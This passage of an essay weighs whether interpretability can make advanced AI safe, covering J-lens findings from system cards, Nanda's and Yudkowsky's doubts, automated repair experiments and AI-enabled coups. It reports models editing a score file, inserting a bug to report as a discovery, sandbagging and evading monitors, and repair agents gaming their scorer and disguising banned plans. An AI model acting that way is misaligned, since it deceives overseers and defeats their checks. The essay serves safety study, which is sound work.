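Other examples come from the checks Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In another, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the moment the model changed course. Nobody had planted these goals or impulses. But the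 researchers were examining transcripts in which the misconduct was already visible, so the examples show that internal signs accompanied the misconduct, but don't show that the lens would have found it unaided.

Developers now publish some evidence of this kind in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. According to the company's interpretability analyses, the model represents these actions as transgressive while it takes them. A model that doesn't recognise a boundary needs different training from one that recognises it and crosses it anyway. Anthropic also reports that the model is sometimes aware that it is being tested without saying so.

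One critique of these reports is *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, which reviews the card for an earlier model. It argues that Anthropic's methods miss reasoning the model doesn't write out and underestimate how often the model recognises a test. It adds that the evaluators are mostly from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The review concludes that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

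### What success with a planted goal tells us

Researchers plant a goal in a model so that they can check whether auditors identify it correctly. When auditors succeed, they show that a hidden goal can leave readable traces in a present-day model, even if the model has learned to conceal it. This refutes the claim that inspection is hopeless in principle.

We learn less about goals that arise by accident. The researchers counted the words "reward" and "bias" because they knew what the red team had planted. Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing system had come to favour suppliers who answer emails quickly. An inspector wouldn't know which words to look for, and its concept might not correspond to any one word. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens can identify only concepts that are a single item in the model's vocabulary.

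Planting a goal may also leave traces that the lens detects. In the model that learned to cheat, the suspicious words were already prominent after training on documents about cheating, before it had practised cheating. Some of the signal may have come from those documents. Practice strengthened the signal, and nobody had trained the broader misbehaviour, so this case is closer to a natural one than the chocolate recipes are. But a goal that emerged from thousands of small adjustments, with no document describing it, could produce a much fainter signal.

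A goal could also be somewhere the lens doesn't reach. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Writing Spanish is so well practised that it doesn't use the part of the model that the lens reads, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might not use it either. A goal that had shaped a system's behaviour throughout training might well be practised enough to bypass that part too.

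Even when alarming words appear, someone has to work out what they mean. As with Chalmers's example of killing and humans, a list of active concepts doesn't show whether the model is planning harm or suspecting it. In the blackmail test, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder" just before Sonnet 4.5 replied, but the unaltered model never attempted blackmail. In another test, "fraud" and "poison" appeared because the model had correctly spotted that somebody was feeding it forged search results.

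### Nanda's doubts about reliability

Neel Nanda leads the team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models. In his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), he calls the J-lens paper fantastic and reports that he reproduced its core claims on an open-weight model. He expects the lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses to auditors. He expects many false alarms and doesn't expect it to flag everything important, and he adds that basically no existing interpretability technique is that reliable.

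Nanda had made the general argument in 2025, partly in response to Amodei's essay. He was criticising the view, which he had once accepted, that inspection could lead to highly reliable safeguards because a deceptive system would find it much harder to fake its thoughts than its behaviour. He agrees that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but objects that people hold those tests to a strict standard and then forget to apply it to inspection.

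Inspection has deep flaws even if no system is trying to hide anything. The concepts inside a model overlap, and the tools that separate them introduce errors. It is also very hard to show that a model contains no deception. If inspectors have explained 99 per cent of a model and found none, it could be in the remaining 1 per cent, and nobody knows how much they would have to explain to be confident there is none. Nanda suggests a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability, and he doesn't think inspection or behavioural testing is on course to meet it for systems far cleverer than we are.

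He makes an exception for breakthroughs, including any made by large numbers of advanced AI systems doing the research themselves, because he feels unable to predict what those systems would find. Otherwise he recommends combining many imperfect methods, including inspection. He thinks this could help a great deal with the first very powerful systems, which should be easier to check than later ones.

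Amodei is right that scanning models for dangerous goals is well worth doing, but Nanda is also right that nobody should rely on it alone. Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in ten has a dangerous hidden goal, that a scan catches nine in ten of those, and that developers discard every model it catches. About one in 91 of the models that pass will still be dangerous, compared with one in ten without the scan. If developers release 60 models that pass, and the misses are independent, there is roughly an even chance that at least one is dangerous.

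The illustration probably overstates how useful the scan is, because the scan's misses may not be random. The scan is most likely to miss the goals that differ most from anything researchers have practised on, and some of those could be the most dangerous.

Nanda's argument gives us a reason to doubt that we will get reliable inspection, at least from the methods people are developing now. It doesn't refute the claim that reliable inspection would remove much of the danger if we had it.

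### Whether inspection will arrive in time

Amodei shares some of that doubt, although his is mostly about timing. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced AI, within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's target was to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. But he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He called it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

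In the meantime, developers have relied heavily on reading the chain of thought, and this has become harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations undetected and sometimes got away with sabotage.

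OpenAI notes that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text. It also judges Astra to be better aligned than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The drop may well reflect a real improvement, but it is harder to interpret when the model has also become better at avoiding flags.

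A change in design may be part of the explanation. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a process that leaves some of Astra's reasoning in a form other than natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the original report had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited its use of the design. The worry is still understandable, because the more a model can reason without writing, the less we can learn from its chain of thought.

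Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, but interpretability can also lose ground because developers can make their systems harder to read, either by accident or because a less readable design is cheaper to run. OpenAI responded to the Astra results by saying that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. That would mean relying more on tools like the J-lens, which so far work best when researchers already know what they are looking for.

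## The view that seeing a bad goal does not remove it

In item 26 of *AGI Ruin*, his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky considers something like a world where better tools let developers read the goals of every system they train. He concludes that we would still die, only "with more dignity". In his example, DeepMind discovers that a system too weak to kill us is planning to do so and refuses to run it, but Facebook destroys the world with its own system two years later.

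The rival is a problem in this story because the cautious developer has no safe design to offer it. Yudkowsky claims that knowing a medium-strength system plans to kill us doesn't let us build a high-strength system without such a plan. If it did let us build a safe system, and that system cost little extra, the rival would probably use the design too.

He doesn't think a safe design is impossible. If we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work, he thinks we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares our position with an episode in the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks passed signals through a function called the sigmoid, which is terrible at carrying training corrections back through many layers. Its replacement, the ReLU, is just max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative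 ones into zero. Researchers knew that deep networks were hard to train long before they adopted this fix.

So a fault can be visible for years before anyone finds a very simple remedy. But researchers found the remedy by experimenting on networks that couldn't hurt anybody. The example supports Yudkowsky's pessimism only if developers can't experiment in the same way on dangerous AI, or won't have time to.

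### Training until the alarm stops

Item 27 is an objection to repairing a system by training it until a goal-reading tool no longer reports a problem. Training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that the detector misses, because it flags neither. The objection would not apply to a detector that never missed anything, but a real one will probably miss some bad thoughts, and this kind of training would tend to produce them.

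How much this matters depends on what developers do with the systems that fail. Suppose 30 per cent of trained systems are misaligned, and a test catches 95 per cent of those while wrongly failing 5 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 15 of the 300 misaligned ones and 665 of the 700 sound ones pass. So about 2 per cent of the 680 systems that pass are misaligned.

If the developer discards each system that fails and trains a new one, the figure stays at 2 per cent however many attempts it takes, provided that each new system is independent of the last and equally likely to be misaligned. Since 68 per cent of systems pass, the developer would need about one and a half training runs on average.

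Suppose the developer instead keeps the 320 systems that failed and trains them further until they pass. Of these, 285 are misaligned. The extra training will give some of them better goals and teach others to pass with the goals they already had. If it hides the problem in half of them and does no harm to the sound systems, about 16 per cent of the final 1,000 will be misaligned. If it hides the problem every time, 30 per cent will be misaligned, as before the test, and the test will only have made everybody more confident. On these numbers, further training leaves a smaller share of systems misaligned than discarding does only if it hides the problem in fewer than about one case in 40.

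Retraining from scratch doesn't guarantee that the bad goal will go away either, because the cause may be something every run shares, such as the data or the scoring rule. Suppose 30 per cent of training recipes always produce misaligned systems and the others never do. If each inspection has a 5 per cent chance of passing a misaligned system, a developer who keeps rerunning a bad recipe will get a pass after 20 attempts on average, and the system that passes will be just as misaligned as the ones that failed.

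In that situation, the developer should pay attention to the earlier failures. If the test's mistakes are independent from run to run, a system that passes on the first attempt has a 2 per cent chance of being misaligned. The chance is 30 per cent for a system that passes on the second attempt, because the failure and the pass cancel out, and 89 per cent for one that passes on the third. After two failures, the developer should therefore change the recipe rather than hope for a pass.

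Nobody knows how closely real training runs resemble fresh draws. Developers who want the 2 per cent figure should at least vary what they do between attempts and keep the test out of training.

### Repairs that do not last

Even if a repair really changes a system's goal, the new goal may not survive as the system becomes more capable. In item 12, Yudkowsky warns that problems may not show up at safe levels of intelligence, or may recur after a first patch suppresses them.

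In item 13, he guesses how many problems would appear late. He takes the case of a system that deliberately changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. If this problem appears about as early as the average one, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after it. He makes clear that this is a guess made without other information. If we count the signs that current models recognise tests as an early form of this problem, his guess would mean that about half of the problems are still to come.

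Developers could try to provoke the later problems early and study them in the laboratory. Anthropic made a modest attempt at this when it planted a goal for its auditing experiment. Yudkowsky replies that developers would have to foresee all the really dangerous problems, bring them about in the right form, and find solutions that still work when the real problems arrive. In item 14, he expects that training a system against a toy version of a takeover would produce only local patches to its thinking, which would not hold in a superintelligence that thinks very differently.

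He also offers a reason why abilities should carry over better than goals. He thinks intelligence has a relatively simple core, which training can find because it helps with almost every task, but alignment has no equally simple core. He compares training a capable system to accept correction with teaching 222 + 222 = 555 to a system that understands arithmetic. The system may give that answer in training, but the exception is likely to fail on new problems.

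The comparison assumes that accepting correction conflicts with the rest of a system's reasoning as badly as a false sum conflicts with arithmetic. That may be true of a system that pursues one goal above everything else, but it's less obviously true of a system with several goals, including respecting its operators' decisions. People often keep promises that get in the way of their other plans, and they don't usually stop doing so when they become better at planning.

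A system's goals could also change when it reflects on them. Yudkowsky says this happened to humans. In his account, they started to examine themselves and culture shaped them more and more, and then many of the things that had kept them reproducing, as evolution had selected them to do, failed at about the same time. An inspector can read the goal a system has now, but the system may not yet have formed any goal about questions it hasn't considered.

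A system may also give its successor systems a different goal from its own. Suppose the furniture company's purchasing system wants low costs for the firm, and it sets up a dozen smaller agents to bargain with individual suppliers. It tells each of them to get the lowest quote, because that is easy to measure. The agents then accept quotes with hidden service charges, even though the goal the owner inspected has not changed. The owner would have to inspect the agents too.

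These problems undermine a certificate that a developer issues once and relies on forever. Repeated inspection could catch them, unless the system's abilities jump too far between checks.

### What engineers could do with a visible fault

Detection doesn't fix anything by itself, but it lets people see whether their attempted fixes work. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues, in the context of scheming, that developers who can detect misalignment can study ways to prevent or remove it by iterating against their detectors, or even training against them. This is more useful when the detectors are more robust, according to the article.

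A developer with a weak detector can't tell whether a change removed a bad goal or only hid it, and could spend years refining methods that only hide it. If inspection stays reliable after the change, the developer can tell, and alignment becomes more like ordinary engineering. Item 26 is weakest in this case, because although knowing about a fault isn't enough to fix it, being able to check a hundred proposed fixes is a big help in finding one that works.

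In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that if we had excellent interpretability tools, we could find where a system holds its goal and replace it with a different one. He calls this "retargeting the search."

Wentworth assumes that the system contains a general-purpose search process, a part that can take any goal and look for ways to achieve it, much as a route planner takes any destination. He also assumes that the system has formed its own concept of something we would be happy for it to pursue, such as what the user intends. The developer would identify both and make that concept the goal of the search.

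This would let developers set a system's goal as well as read it. Wentworth says it would completely eliminate the problem of a system learning a different goal from the intended one. But he says developers would still have to choose the target, and would probably have to retarget the system repeatedly during training so that it didn't become dangerous before they changed its goal. He also doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target would mean "game over".

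Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted in the comments that real systems would be built this way, because search takes a lot of computation. A system that can run 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans, so it might compare ten, or a million, and choose the best. Its behavior would then depend mostly on which plans it generated. If the purchasing system only generates deals that raise its quarterly score, having it choose the one with the lowest real cost may not help much.

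Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that is strong partly because it has many shortcuts for judging whether a move is likely to win. If its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, those shortcuts would no longer help, and its table of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth largely accepted that training favours specialised shortcuts, but replied that systems this specialised wouldn't be the general ones that pose most of the danger. Shah worried that a developer might have to replace a system's shortcuts as well as its goal. Wentworth answered that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for instance, straight-line distance is a useful guide whichever exit you want to reach. He added that people can take on almost any task. Someone he knew had been asked at work to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice,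 and to ship books abroad in time for Christmas.

Shah eventually accepted that retargeting might work on a system that repeatedly uses the same search process to solve smaller problems, but he still expected search to play a minor part in real systems. The disagreement is about how future AI systems will think. Argument alone can't settle it, but inspection might, by revealing whether a system has one goal that a developer could overwrite or a large collection of habits.

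Retargeting is still the last step of Wentworth's plan in *The Plan − 2025 Update*. It comes after sorting out basic confusions about agency and abstraction, so that interpretability works and generalises robustly. For now, the evidence about repairing bad goals therefore comes from training.

### The August 2026 repair experiments

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) had AI agents look for ways to train faults out of other models. An earlier agent, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), had already reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. Chen, Wen and Kirchner covered ten failures and tested the repairs more thoroughly. For each failure, the agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers kept a further test hidden.

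| Failure | What the model does | What was new in the hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth | New questions, with pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | A different family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction smuggled into the material it is processing | The model works as an agent with tools |
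| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | Different games from the same collection |
| Deception | States something it privately knows is false when under pressure | A different incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source doesn't support | Checking the accuracy of summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive what it writes | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
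| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | Cases under a different regulation |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Choices in text adventures |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, and used it to train a small open-weight model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. They weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test data.

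The score for each benchmark is the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A value of 0 means no improvement over the original model, and 1 means a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method couldn't make up for failing one by doing well on the others. If a method closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53 per cent but the geometric mean is zero.

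The leading method beat the original model on the hidden test for all ten failures. The selected methods also did better on almost every failure under Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new scenarios and tries to draw out bad behaviour over several turns. These methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent. The agents had an advantage, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

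These results bear on item 27 because the agents were optimising against detectors of bad behaviour. The improvement didn't generalise when they optimised against only one benchmark, as Yudkowsky would predict, but it carried over to tests they had never seen when they optimised against several different ones. So, at least in small models with visible faults, training against a detector can do more than teach evasion. A hidden test can help show whether training removed a fault or only hid it.

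However, mitigating a failure doesn't necessarily remove it. In a set of comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system of agents closed only 23 to 29 per cent of the gap. The repairs may also have made models worse at following instructions. According to the first version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, scores for this fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed the check on general ability, which reliably catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The revised title leaves out "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

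Some of the agents cheated in ways that illustrate the problem with retraining a model until it passes a test. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted essentially the same model, hoping to get a higher score by luck. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others built training data to imitate the benchmarks or disguised a banned plan to get it past the program that reviewed it. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

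### Repairing a system stronger than the repairer

In the main experiments, a strong model repaired much weaker ones. Yudkowsky worries about the reverse, so a smaller experiment at the end of the study is more relevant. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to repair, one that had received some, but not most, of Anthropic's usual alignment training. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158.

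Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. It had to address all ten failures together. The researchers rejected any solution that made one failure much worse, made the model better at recognising tests, or made it refuse harmless requests more often. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65 per cent for alignment on a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8.

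This is encouraging, but two points on the index is a small gap, and nothing in the study indicates that the early Opus 4.8 was trying to preserve its goals. Petri also measures behaviour, so it can't rule out that a system behaves well only during tests. Chen and colleagues say they didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, so their study leaves the carry-over problem open. They also point out that agents can't work on a failure that nobody has a test for.

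In a separate project, Anthropic had AI agents study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and it reports that the agents outperformed human researchers. This is closer to the problem Yudkowsky has in mind, but laboratory progress doesn't show that the methods would work on a system much smarter than the people in charge of it.

Repairing production models has been less straightforward than in these experiments. When Anthropic assessed the alignment of its models after a series of cybersecurity incidents, it couldn't identify a single root cause. But it found that biased reasoning had become less common in successive production models, and hypothesised that changes to training were responsible. This suggests that developers can reduce a fault without fully understanding it. However, the company's checks before release hadn't detected misalignment this severe,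 so it had no chance to repair the fault in advance.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute raise the most detailed doubts about handing repair over to AI systems. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next and to assess whether it is safe. They argue that this could go badly wrong even if none of the agents is scheming.

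They worry about errors that nobody notices. Researchers can't measure alignment directly, so they rely on stand-ins such as honesty tests and have to judge how much these reveal. Human judgement on such questions is often systematically flawed. AI agents trained to produce research that people approve of will tend to make the mistakes that people are least likely to catch. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier errors, but an overconfident assessment of alignment could lead to the release of a misaligned system before anybody found the error.

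This argument relies heavily on opacity. If inspectors could reliably read the next system's goals, they could check the agents' work much more directly and would catch many errors that now go unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues also mention, but set aside, the possibility that the agents and humans together find no way to align the next system and know that they have failed. Inspection does nothing to prevent this failure, which Yudkowsky describes in item 26.

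How likely it is depends partly on the size of the step between generations. As Bowkis and colleagues describe the plan, the hope is that if each step is small, the current system will be able to do the research needed to align the next one. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 offers some support for this over a very small step. Yudkowsky expects at least one step to be large, and no repair experiment has yet tested a large step.

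## The view that the main danger is what people do with obedient AI

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger would remain even if developers could read the goals of every system they train and repair the bad ones, because it comes from the power that advanced AI gives to whoever uses it. He uses ASI, or artificial superintelligence, to mean systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task and can act in the physical world. If these systems bring far more destructive power than humanity already has, he thinks civilisation is in a lot of trouble whether or not people control them.

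Many people would call this *misuse*, meaning serious harm that people deliberately cause with an obedient AI system. Nielsen concedes that the label is in some sense literally true, but he objects to treating misuse and rogue AI as separate problems, because a remedy for one can make the other worse. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, began developing the method in the mid-2010s, and it later made ChatGPT polite enough to become a huge commercial success. In Nielsen's account, that success helped start the race to build superintelligence.

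### Dangerous knowledge and removable safeguards

Nielsen starts from the claim that any deep understanding of the world can serve both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics helped produce semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also nuclear weapons, and he thinks nobody could have had the benefits without the weapons. A superintelligence that was very good at discovering useful truths would also discover closely related dangerous ones.

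Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult who asks such a system to design a virus that could kill most of humanity, and to help release it. Developers can train their systems to refuse, as they already do with some success, but he argues that many groups won't want those safeguards. Armies are unlikely to accept an AI system that withholds dangerous truths from them, and so are some open-source developers and people who think AI should seek the truth without restriction.

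Safeguards are also easy to remove. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars on further training to make an open-weight model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Nielsen thinks understanding reality as deeply as possible is inherently a clearer goal than building safeguards. Safeguards require people to agree on which truths are too dangerous to reveal, and he expects them to keep disagreeing.

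This step is convincing for open-weight models but less convincing for others. Someone who can use a model only through its developer's servers can't retrain it at will and usually has to trick it instead, which the developer may notice. How easily people can remove safeguards therefore depends largely on who has the weights.

Some people would certainly make the cultist's request. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including some with scientific expertise, and its leaders set out to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. Nielsen quotes a historian who says police found that the cult had enough sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens, which suggests that wanting mass destruction, even with trained scientists, isn't enough to achieve it. Nielsen fears that AI would supply the missing competence.

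### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A more competent cult could end civilisation only if there is a way for a small group to do it. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He attributes our not having drawn one yet to luck, and we can't uninvent a technology once we have it.

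To show what a black ball could be like, Bostrom imagines that the physicists of the 1930s had discovered a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could close every physics department, but somebody would leak the secret or work it out again. It could try to confiscate all the glass, but people would hide some. Extortionists, nihilists and a few people who just wanted to see what happened would destroy many cities. In reality a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that before doing the research.

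Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
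3. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

The danger depends greatly on how many people can get hold of a technology. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would use it in any given year, and that people decide independently. The chance that somebody uses it within ten years is about 0.1 per cent if a thousand people have access, and about 63 per cent if a million do. An AI system that made the technology easier to build could increase the number of people with access from a thousand to a million while doing exactly what each user asked.

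Nielsen uses a stricter version of the hypothesis, asking whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of it. One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Scientists who had been working towards mirror life publicly gave it up in 2024 after considering the danger. Another candidate is a simple nuclear weapon, which Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, believed was possible. Fissile material is still hard to get, however.

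Nobody has found a recipe for ruin, and we have little evidence about whether one exists. Nielsen thinks one probably does, but he says that an acquaintance he greatly respects thinks it extremely unlikely, and he admits that neither of them can prove their view. Bostrom considers his own, less demanding hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. That seems fair, but Nielsen's hypothesis needs more support because it requires a technology that is cheap and kills nearly everyone, not just one that could devastate civilisation.

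In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable to cases like the easy bomb. He also warns about the downsides of relying too much on governance to prevent such cases.

### War, and coups by people who command loyal AI

Very few people want to end the world, but many want power over others. Nielsen expects that in a vulnerable world, competition for power would push people towards dangerous technologies even if none of them wanted a catastrophe.

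In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin considers disasters caused by human decisions about AI rather than by AI systems defying their operators. He sorts most of them into war, totalitarianism and decay (a gradual weakening of society). He ranks war as the biggest threat because new technologies have often done harm through war, and because AI could produce new weapons or lead rival states to believe that whoever wins the AI race wins everything. He admits that his ratings come from intuition rather than rigorous analysis.

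A small group might also use AI against its own country. Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI systems that could do these people's jobs would remove this obstacle, and describes three ways it could happen. A head of state could openly replace people with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone who helps to build AI systems could hide a loyalty in them before an army or government adopts them. Or a few people in a company or government could have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan a coup, hack opponents and design weapons.

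Davidson considers this risk about as important as AI takeover, in which misaligned systems hold lasting control of the world, and much more neglected. In *AI-enabled coups*, he treats the two dangers as closely analogous. Martin, however, rates the plausibility of totalitarianism as low. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Martin is rating a regime that controls most of humanity and never falls, while *AI-enabled coups* focuses on the seizure of a single country. A coup would be far more likely than a permanent world dictatorship, but less likely to be an existential catastrophe.

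Inspection could make coups easier. A contributor to the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone attempting one would have to trust his AI systems to hand over the power they seized, at a time when he couldn't easily use people to control them. This would make it much easier for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. At present, a plotter has a reason to hesitate because he can't check whether his systems are loyal. He would lose that reason if he could read their goals.

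### What inspection could and could not prevent

Of all kinds of misuse, inspection deals best with secret loyalties, because they are hidden goals that a person has put into the system. Suppose the vendor of the furniture company's purchasing system secretly owns part of a timber firm and has trained the system to favour that firm. If the furniture company's owner can read the system's goals, he will find this loyalty before it costs him anything. A parliament could likewise discover that the army's new AI systems would obey a particular general over the law.

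The auditing experiment with the planted fault is also more relevant to secret loyalties than to goals that arise by accident, because secret loyalties are planted too. But a real plotter would probably work harder than a research team to hide the loyalty, and might control the inspectors. An inspection run by the company that planted the loyalty would provide very little assurance.

Inspecting more than an AI's goals might also expose the weak safeguards and dangerous knowledge that Amodei worries about. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, explain why knowledge is hard to check from outside. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left the genomes of viruses known to infect people out of its training data. Another team trained the published model on such data and recovered a modest version of one of the abilities the developers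 had tried to exclude. Chan and colleagues see an emerging role for interpretability in checking whether a dangerous ability is gone.

That check would be most useful before a developer publishes a model's weights, because afterwards the developer can't take them back. Even then, it would apply only to the model as published and couldn't prevent someone from teaching the model new things later.

Suppose the owner of the furniture company tells the purchasing system to forge invoices so that a bank will lend him more money. An inspector who reads the system's goals will find that it does what the owner wants. The bad goal is the owner's, and the inspection doesn't cover his goals. The same problem arises when a state orders its AI systems to attack a neighbour, or when someone removes the safeguards from an open-weight model. We can't learn from a developer's inspection certificate what a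 stranger will do with an altered copy.

Inspection could still help if people wanted systems that refuse certain orders. A legislature could require every military AI system to reject unlawful commands, whoever gives them, and have its own inspectors confirm that the systems are disposed to do so. At present it would have to rely on tests that a system might recognise as tests. But the people most likely to misuse AI wouldn't ask for this requirement, and some of them would be able to block it.

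Nielsen similarly says that safety in general is a property of a system in a particular environment, not of the system alone. A safer match doesn't protect a town from fire if the buildings stay the same.

### How much AI helps with biological weapons

Nielsen thinks early AI systems gave an attacker little that he couldn't find by searching the web, but that better ones increasingly combine scattered sources into something he can act on. Several trials have tested how much AI adds by comparing people who had it with people who had only the internet.

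Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the leading models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people in the AI group achieved (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

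This result is weaker evidence that AI doesn't help than it looks, because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent in the two groups. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. In a later analysis of all five tasks together, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The range includes no benefit, but it probably rules out a very large one. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

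Laboratory work seems to require skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the participants who used AI more weren't noticeably more successful. The models also made mistakes that a novice couldn't easily spot.

However, the trial didn't test the most dangerous combination of people and models. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because models keep improving. But the trial was easier than a real attempt in one respect, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials.

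The results are different for work done on a computer. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published trials, novices with AI in one 57-person study were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. Earlier trials of planning and information-gathering had mostly found no significant benefit. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI currently helps mainly with digital tasks, and that physical skill is still a substantial barrier. According to a later analysis they mention, people exaggerate this barrier.

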